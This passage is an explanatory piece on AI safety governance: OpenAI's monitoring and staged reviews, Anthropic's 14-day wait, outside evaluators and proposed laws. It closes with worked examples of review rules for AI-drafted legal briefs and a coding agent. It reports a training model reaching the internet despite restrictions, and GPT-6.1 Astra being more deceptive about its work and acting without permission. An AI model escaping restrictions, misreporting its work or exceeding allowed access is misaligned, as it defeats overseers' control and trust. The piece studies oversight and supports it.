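A second incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The mechanism for stopping training automatically failed, so engineers had to end the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

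The alert met its target but the stop failed, so anyone who checked only the alert would have thought the rule was working. OpenAI has since moved frontier training to systems with no live internet access. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese site 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Unannounced drills would supply some of the missing evidence. Once a month, a team could plant a harmless imitation of a breach and measure how long the model keeps producing output, much as planted errors are used to test human reviewers.

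### The review before each stage and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in isolation, then staff use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how well the model behaves. Later the model gets more access, so its behaviour has to be more trustworthy.

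The review needs no deadline, because the model is on hold until the review is finished. It is less clear who owns the review, because OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, without specifying which decisions each will see.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

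OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without pointing to a capability threshold. The model had become worse behaved, which an if-then commitment about dangerous abilities wouldn't necessarily catch, so the case supports leaving room for judgement. But relying on judgement also leaves outsiders unable to predict the next decision. OpenAI could publish how far a model's honesty score may fall below its predecessor's before the company withholds it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. Holding back one version in a quick series of releases is a smaller loss than abandoning a model altogether.

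### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that, after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented this as an experiment and a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he may lengthen the period and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

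The rule sets a wait of clear length, starting from an event that leaves a record. How much it slows development depends on how fast models improve one another. If each generation now takes 60 days and work on the next can't begin until the 14-day wait is over, the cycle grows to 74 days, almost a quarter longer. If AI could build its successor in five days, the cycle would grow to 19 days, almost four times as long. The current effect is smaller than in the 60-day example because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule therefore slows development only slightly today, but would slow it greatly in the situation Amodei fears, provided the company still followed it.

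Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, as long as Anthropic has found the model safe to use internally. Without the exemption, people who need to study the new model couldn't use it for some of their work. But many safety projects also improve a model's capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt. It compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which twice did something the instructions prohibited in capital letters.

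Software can enforce part of the wait. Anthropic could require researchers to state the purpose of each job that uses a new model, and could block capabilities work from using the model for 14 days, much as Control Room blocks jobs without authorisation. Someone, preferably outside the team that wants access, would still have to classify mixed projects, and an outside evaluator could later check a sample.

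Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Meanwhile, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

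If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. It hasn't published a test for this, so the delay has a minimum length but no stated condition for ending it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't confirm the original November date or see when training starts. The author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

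### Critics of self-made rules

John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. He said they had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but hadn't adopted them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares their position to Boeing's before the 737 Max crashes, when pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

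Other critics focus on the power to change the rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that people relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions, and that breaking those promises makes later ones harder to believe, but thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. In a follow-up post, thezvi reads the policy as only a plan that rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

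*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It supports the new reports, though they still depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

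This defence is persuasive for promises that Anthropic couldn't keep. It's weaker for promises that had only become hard to keep, and only the company has the information to tell which are which. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei has answered by listing decisions in which Anthropic gave something up, including holding back its model Mythos. These decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they don't bind the company, or a later chief executive, to do the same again.

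Public goals with dates offer a partial check. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with results from the programme. The goal is better than most because it has a measure and a deadline, but Anthropic both set the target and graded the result.

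### What METR could check

Anthropic let METR examine its rate of progress in 2026. METR's researchers saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the researchers estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

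The doubling in speed that METR found differs from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR compared one year with the year before on a particular kind of task, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capability and takes as its baseline the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed significantly. Still, the outside group's figure was close enough to the threshold that Anthropic had to explain its position, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of that policy.

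McCandlish said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and acknowledged that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published version. He argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what caused the speed-up would help others go faster. He may be right, but readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models. However, METR works by invitation, and it measured how fast Anthropic was moving, not whether Anthropic obeyed its own rules.

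Under the plan Amodei published in September, each frontier company would embed outside evaluators, with continuing access similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who see most of a company can still catch many breaches, but the company chooses what to withhold from them.

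### Putting the rules into law

California penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as meeting the legal baseline and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises it as weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for the legally enforceable framework.

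*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, proposing that developers be required to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block training or deployment if safeguards fell short of a model's abilities. Embedded evaluators and the wait of 60 to 90 days would become compulsory, and a public authority could extend the wait. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

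These proposals answer the critics' main objection, because someone other than the developer would interpret the rules and could stop the work. They don't yet specify what an auditor must find before an agency acts. In thezvi's view, a company could satisfy a duty to write risk assessments with a document of little value, and mandatory tests matter only if they have consequences.

The waiting period would be the easiest of the five to turn into a working rule. A law could require the developer to notify the agency on the day training ends, name the executive who decides which research is exempt, and log every job that uses the new model before the wait ends. "A model that advances the frontier" would be harder to define. If the developer decides which models qualify, it can avoid the wait by calling its next model a minor update.

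## A worked example: a human-review rule written and tested

A law firm that drafts with AI has an easier job than a legislature regulating frontier models, because it knows what a bad output looks like. The usual failure is a citation to a case that doesn't exist or doesn't support the argument. Suppose a firm files 200 AI-drafted briefs a year, each citing 30 sources on average, and its entire policy is "a human reviews AI outputs".

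### What Iowa and the American Bar Association ask for

Official guidance often adds little to that sentence. The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) requires staff and contractors of state agencies to give each output a "thorough human evaluation and iteration that is appropriate for the task at hand" and forbids them to use outputs verbatim. An employee could obey that ban by changing one word without checking anything. The ban would also do harm in a legal brief, where quotations from judgments must be verbatim.

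Iowa's policy does have some parts that many others lack. It names the cyber policy analyst as the document's owner, provides for waivers and sets a review date of 31 March 2026. But the line for revisions is blank, so a reader can't tell whether anyone has reviewed the policy.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the best-known national guidance for American lawyers on generative AI. It is advisory, and it lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. It is fairly strict about court filings, where lawyers must review citations and analysis and correct errors before submitting. But it suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

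Mississippi's bar copied that passage into its own opinion. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that suppliers keep changing their tools, so past experience is a poor guide. It adds that Opinion 512 itself cites a Stanford study in which legal research companies' AI systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

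The objection seems right for citations. Fifty error-free citations, like the council's 50 error-free test letters, are consistent with an error rate as high as almost 6%. At that rate, about five in six of the firm's briefs would contain at least one bad citation.

### What a signature certifies

Several American courts have recently stated what lawyers vouch for when they sign a filing. The New York row below comes from the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), and the Florida row from the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) describes the Tenth Circuit's rule and the Texas proposal. Steele's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* (2026) covers Connecticut, and JD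 Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* covers the last row.

| Court | When the duty applies | What the filer must do or vouch for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit (federal appeals court in Denver) | Every filing | A human independently verified that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, that each authority supports its point, and that the paper follows the relevant rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
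| Florida | Every filing | The authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| New York's model rule | The filer used AI to prepare the paper | The filer carefully reviewed the paper, and it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | Each court may adopt it, since 1 June 2026 |
| Supreme Court of Texas | Every filing | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval, with no final order by 1 December 2026 |
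| Connecticut | Generative AI produced the material | The filer independently verifies citations, authorities and evidence | Issued in June 2026 |
| Eastern District of Texas (federal) | The filing uses information from AI | The filer verifies its accuracy and quality | Due to take effect on 1 December 2025 |

The duties differ most over real cases that a filer misdescribes. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, decided in September 2026, a man representing himself correctly identified some cases but misstated what they had decided, once reversing the outcome. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) points out that only reading the opinion reveals such errors. The Tenth Circuit's rule clearly covers them. New York's model rule may not cover them because it concerns fabricated material, and Baker Botts reads the Texas proposal as too narrow to cover them. A firm that files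 in several courts would do best to write its own rule to meet the Tenth Circuit's standard.

### The rule, part by part

The rule in the right-hand column is an invented example, and a real firm would have to adapt it to its own courts. The "general counsel" is the lawyer who advises the firm itself.

| Part | Weak draft | Loophole | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "When lawyers use AI to draft a filing" | Lawyers disagree about whether a grammar checker counts | "This rule covers every document that cites a source and that we file with a court or serve on another party, whoever or whatever drafted it." |
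| Owner | "The case team ensures accuracy" | Everyone assumes that a colleague checked | "The lawyer who signs answers for the check. She may name one reviewer to do it, but she opens five sources herself, which the form picks at random." |
| Required act | "Review all citations" | Reading down the list counts as review | "The reviewer opens every source in a legal database or official records, compares each quotation with it, checks that no later decision has overturned it, and logs the page that supports our point. An AI summary of the source doesn't count." |
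| Threshold | "Resolve any serious doubts" | A tired lawyer decides that a doubt isn't serious | "We file no unverified citation. If the reviewer can't find a source, or it doesn't support the point, the signing lawyer removes it and any claim that depends on it." |
| Timeframe | "Before filing" | Two minutes before the deadline is still before filing | "The reviewer finishes at least four working hours before we file. The signing lawyer then removes every citation still unchecked. If anyone later changes a citation, or the sentence it supports, the reviewer checks it again." |
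| Consequence | "Filings should have a completed log" | The clerk may file without one | "The filing clerk submits only the version that the reviewer checked, and only with a complete log." |
| Correction | "Correct errors promptly" | The firm can investigate for a month | "Anyone who doubts a citation we have filed emails the signing lawyer and the general counsel that day. Within two working days of the email, the signing lawyer corrects the filing and explains the error to the court, or records why the citation was right." |
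| Exception | "Partners may approve exceptions" | The partner who is running late excuses herself | "Only the general counsel, or her deputy, may shorten the four hours. She does so in writing, for one filing, and never for her own case. Nobody may excuse an unopened source." |
| Record | "Keep evidence of review" | One tick covers 30 citations | "For each source, the log shows who opened it, when, the supporting page and any change. An auditor from outside the case team tests the reviews every quarter." |

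The rule also covers filings written without AI, because a rule limited to filings that use AI invites arguments about what counts as using it. The Tenth Circuit's first draft, published in September 2026, applied only to documents prepared with generative AI. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* asked the court to clarify whether correcting grammar with AI would count. After the comment period, the court widened the rule to cover all filings, although *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) still describes it as a rule for filings that use AI.

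People also make these mistakes without AI. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit decided against an AI certification rule and instead reminded lawyers of their existing duty to check their filings. Its notice cited a rule about forms in bankruptcy appeals, apparently because someone left a digit out of the number for the lawyer-discipline rule. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* found no evidence that AI was to blame. The court has since corrected the notice.

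*Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, shows why the signing lawyer has to be the owner. A defence brief contained nearly 30 defective citations, and the lawyer who had drafted it with AI said he had delegated the citation check to his co-counsel. The judge imposed a $3,000 sanction on each of them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026). After the trial, the defence attributed a district court's decision to the Tenth Circuit. The lawyer said he had checked the citations this time and had used no AI other than Westlaw, a legal database. The judge doubted that human error alone explained the mistake. A log with a time and a page for each source would have given the lawyer evidence of his checks.

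The signing lawyer's check of five random sources tests whether the reviewer did the work. It is too small to serve as a second review, because if three of the 30 citations are bad, the sample will include at least one of them only 43% of the time. But it would almost certainly catch a reviewer who opened nothing and invented the page numbers.

The required act follows the Tenth Circuit's February 2026 warning to a lawyer in *Picon-Diaz v. Bondi*, which Colorado Politics quotes in *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026). Lawyers must ensure that a cited case is real, contains the quotation and arguably supports the point.

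A ban on filing without a complete log could cause a lawyer to miss the court's deadline, which might lose the client's case. The rule avoids this by removing unchecked citations instead of delaying the brief, so lawyers will want the reviewer to check essential sources first. The four hours also leave time to rewrite an argument if its main cited case turns out not to support it.

The September version of the Tenth Circuit's rule limited the certification to the filer's knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. A court needs some such qualifier, or it would punish honest mistakes as harshly as careless ones. The firm can leave the qualifier out of its instruction to open every source, because it can consider good faith when deciding whether to discipline anyone.

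Lawyers already have a professional duty to correct a material false statement of law they have made to a court. The example rule adds a time limit that starts with the first email. It also requires an explanation, because judges have been harsher on lawyers who concealed their mistakes.

At six minutes a source, the check takes three hours per brief and 600 hours a year. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs $300, each source costs $30 to check. Suppose 2% of the AI's citations are bad and reviewers catch 85% of those. By the cost formula for review thresholds, the check pays for itself if a bad citation that reaches the court does more than about $1,760 of damage on average, counting the harm to the client. With a better tool that gets only 0.2% wrong, the figure would be about $17,600, and a manager might reasonably consider checking only a sample. Briefs in the Tenth Circuit would still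 need every citation checked, because the signature certifies that a human verified all of them.

### Six items before signing

The log records the long check. The signing lawyer also needs a short list for the last pause before she signs, and she should be able to finish it in about a minute and a half:

1. The log has a complete entry for every source in this document.
2. I opened the five sources that the form picked, and each supports our point.
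3. The database shows today that no cited case has been overturned.
4. Every citation that failed the check is gone, and so is any claim that depended on it.
5. This is the version that the reviewer checked.
6. This document follows the assigned judge's own rules on AI.

The fifth item is worth stating even though it looks obvious. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports that the defence in *Coomer* blamed its first set of errors on filing the wrong draft. Software can help by comparing the two files.

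The sixth is there because individual judges may add requirements to the general rules. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* advises lawyers to look these up when they take on a case rather than the night before a deadline. When signing, the lawyer should then only have to compare the document with a note already in the file.

The list leaves out three questions that a drafter might be tempted to include. A lawyer who had checked nothing would sincerely answer yes to "Is this brief accurate?" Two good lawyers can disagree about "Is the legal analysis sound?", and a lawyer can read a case fairly and still lose. The answer to "Did anyone use AI?" makes no difference under a rule that covers every filing. New York's policy is that courts shouldn't require lawyers to disclose AI use, and Florida adopted its rule mainly to replace varied local orders on disclosure and certification, according to the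 National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). Where a judge does require disclosure, the sixth item covers it.

"Did we keep client secrets out of the AI tool?" is at least as important as anything on the list, but it belongs on the screen where a lawyer first opens the tool. By the time the brief is ready to sign, any secret entered into the tool has already left the firm. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) run to 96 pages and also cover fees, conflicts of interest and advertising, which lawyers need to know about but don't need to review just before signing.

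### Sixty seeded errors

The firm's auditor tests whether reviewers notice bad citations, which a complete log doesn't show. The auditor takes copies of 20 briefs from closed cases and plants three errors in each: an invented case, an altered quotation and a real case cited for something it didn't decide. Ten reviewers check two briefs each, using the normal log. The auditor keeps the copies out of the filing system because a planted error that reached a court would be as bad as a real one.

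Suppose the reviewers catch 51 of the 60 errors, or 85%. With so few errors, that figure is uncertain. For a share *p* out of *n* trials, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The confidence interval for the share of bad citations that reviewers catch runs from about 74% to 92%. If 2% of the AI's citations are bad, the firm's 6,000 citations a year include 120 bad ones. Reviewers would miss 18 of them at a catch rate of 85%, but across the interval they could miss from about 10 to 31. A test with about 200 seeded errors would narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points either side.

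The real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats the 60 results as independent, and they aren't if two careless reviewers account for most of the misses. The test is also easier than normal work because every brief contains three errors, compared with an average of 0.6 in the AI's own drafts, and people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The reviewers may also have guessed they were being tested. For both reasons, the 85% is probably too high.

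The auditor should also count the sound citations that reviewers rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.

The firm has to decide before the test which results would force it to revise the rule, or a partner will explain away whatever it finds. One reasonable limit is six misses in total. Reviewers who catch 95% of errors would exceed that limit by chance about 3% of the time, and reviewers who catch only 80% would have about the same chance of staying within it. Missing even one invented case should also force a revision, since anyone who tried to open the source would have found nothing there.

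Nine misses are over the limit, so the firm has to revise. The breakdown indicates where:

| Type of seeded error | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 20 | 0 |
| Altered quotation | 18 | 2 |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | 13 | 7 |

In seven of the nine errors that the reviewers missed, the cited case is real but doesn't support the point. Presumably the reviewers opened the case, found a page that discussed the right subject, logged the page number and moved on. They caught 85% of all the errors but only 65% of those that a simple lookup can't find. There were only 20 errors of that kind, so the interval for the 65% rate is wide, from 43% to 82%.

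The firm could therefore add a sentence to the required act: "For each case, the reviewer copies into the log the sentence that supports our point, and writes down which side won." This makes it harder to log a page without understanding it, and should expose a case cited for the opposite of its outcome. If the extra step takes two minutes per case and 20 of the 30 sources are cases, it adds 40 minutes to each brief. The auditor then repeats the test with different briefs to see whether the extra time was worth it.

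### What four other measures can hide

The firm can't run a seeded test every week, so it also needs figures it can take from its existing log and email. The results below are invented and cover a quarter with 50 briefs.

| Measure | Result | What it can hide | What should force a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per source | Median of 6 minutes | Sources left open over lunch, and a fast group below the median | More than one entry in 20 takes under a minute |
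| Briefs changed after review | 40% | Trivial edits, and corrections that were themselves wrong | The share halves from one quarter to the next and a new seeded test finds more than six misses |
| Exceptions granted | 3 | Lawyers who ignored the four hours without asking | More than 5, or 3 for the same lawyer |
| Errors found after filing | 1 | Errors that neither the court nor the opponent noticed | Any invented case, or more than 5 errors of any kind |

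The share of briefs changed is the easiest of these figures to misread. With 2% of citations bad and reviewers catching 85% of them, reviewers should correct at least one citation in about 40% of briefs. If the share drops to 20%, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. The log would look the same in both cases, so the firm needs another seeded test to tell.

A low count of errors found after filing can also be misleading. At 18 missed errors a year, about 4.5 reach a court each quarter. If courts and opponents notice half of them, the firm should hear of about two a quarter, but in roughly one quarter out of ten it will hear of none by chance. A whole year without a report would be very unlikely at that rate, and might mean that the AI is making fewer errors than the firm assumed or that people are not reporting the ones they find.

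Frequent exceptions aren't necessarily the lawyers' fault. If the general counsel shortens the four-hour limit for one brief in five, the limit may be too long for the firm's work. If nearly all the exceptions go to one partner, the limit is probably fine, and the managing partner needs to find out why that partner's briefs are always late.

### A shorter version for a coding agent

The New York State Bar Association has a separate guideline for AI systems "authorized to act". An agent with access to a company's live systems can delete customers' data before anyone has read its plan, whereas a brief has no effect until somebody files it. But software can block some of the agent's actions, while the law firm relies mostly on people to follow its rule. The example below is for a company whose coding agent maintains an online shop.

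| Part | Wording for the coding agent | Change from the law firm's rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Any change to live code, data or settings" | Covers actions instead of documents | Software: the agent's account can't write to live systems, and only the release system can |
| Owner | "The engineer who approves the change answers for it" | Almost none | Software blocks unapproved changes, but accountability depends on people |
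| Required act | "The engineer reproduces the fault, reads the fix and can explain every line. All tests pass on a copy of the system." | Running the code replaces opening sources | Software runs the tests; only the engineer can understand the fix |
| Threshold | "The agent never deletes customer data, changes access rights or edits its own limits" | Bans some actions outright | Software |
| Timeframe | "The new version handles 500 customer requests before everyone gets it" | A limited trial replaces the four hours | Software |
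| Consequence | "If two of the 500 fail, the old version returns" | Automatic reversal replaces the filing clerk | Software |
| Correction | "The engineer on call confirms within 15 minutes that the old version works, and tells affected customers within one working day" | Undoing the change comes before explaining it | People |
| Exception | "The head of engineering may skip the 500 requests for one urgent fix. Nobody may give the agent write access." | Same structure | Software ends the permission after one release |

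The record changes least in purpose, but it becomes much easier to keep because the release system can automatically log the change, the approver and the test results.

The trial counts requests instead of minutes because a quiet site might get too few requests in half an hour to reveal a fault. If the shop gets 10,000 requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version, only 50 reach it in 30 minutes. A fault that breaks one request in 100 would stay hidden about 60% of the time. With 500 requests, the same fault would cause two or more failures about 96% of the time. If one request in 10,000 normally fails, the system would reverse only about one in 800 good releases.

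The duty to explain every line comes from AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a model policy for software projects that accept code from outsiders. Contributors must also test their changes and reproduce the problem they claim to fix. The policy bans all submissions from agents, which wouldn't work for a company that uses one, but the duty to explain the code suits the engineer who approves the agent's work. An engineer who can't explain a line shouldn't approve it, even if every test passes, because the AI may have written the tests too.

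The model policy and Iowa's differ on labels. Iowa requires code comments marking where each AI-written part starts and ends, while *Human Responsible* forbids notes about AI tools, on the grounds that disclosure doesn't make a bad contribution acceptable. The online shop needs to know which changes came from the agent, in case a particular version of the model made the same mistake everywhere. It can record this in the release log, where the label survives even if someone later rewrites the code.

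Software limits need testing too, but for them 85% would be far too low. Whenever engineers change the permissions, and at least once a month, a tester should use the agent's account to try each forbidden action on a dummy database. Repeating each attempt sixty times would add little, because a correctly configured block normally stops every attempt and a misconfigured one may stop none. If any attempt succeeds, the company should suspend the agent's account until an engineer has fixed the block and the tester has tried again.
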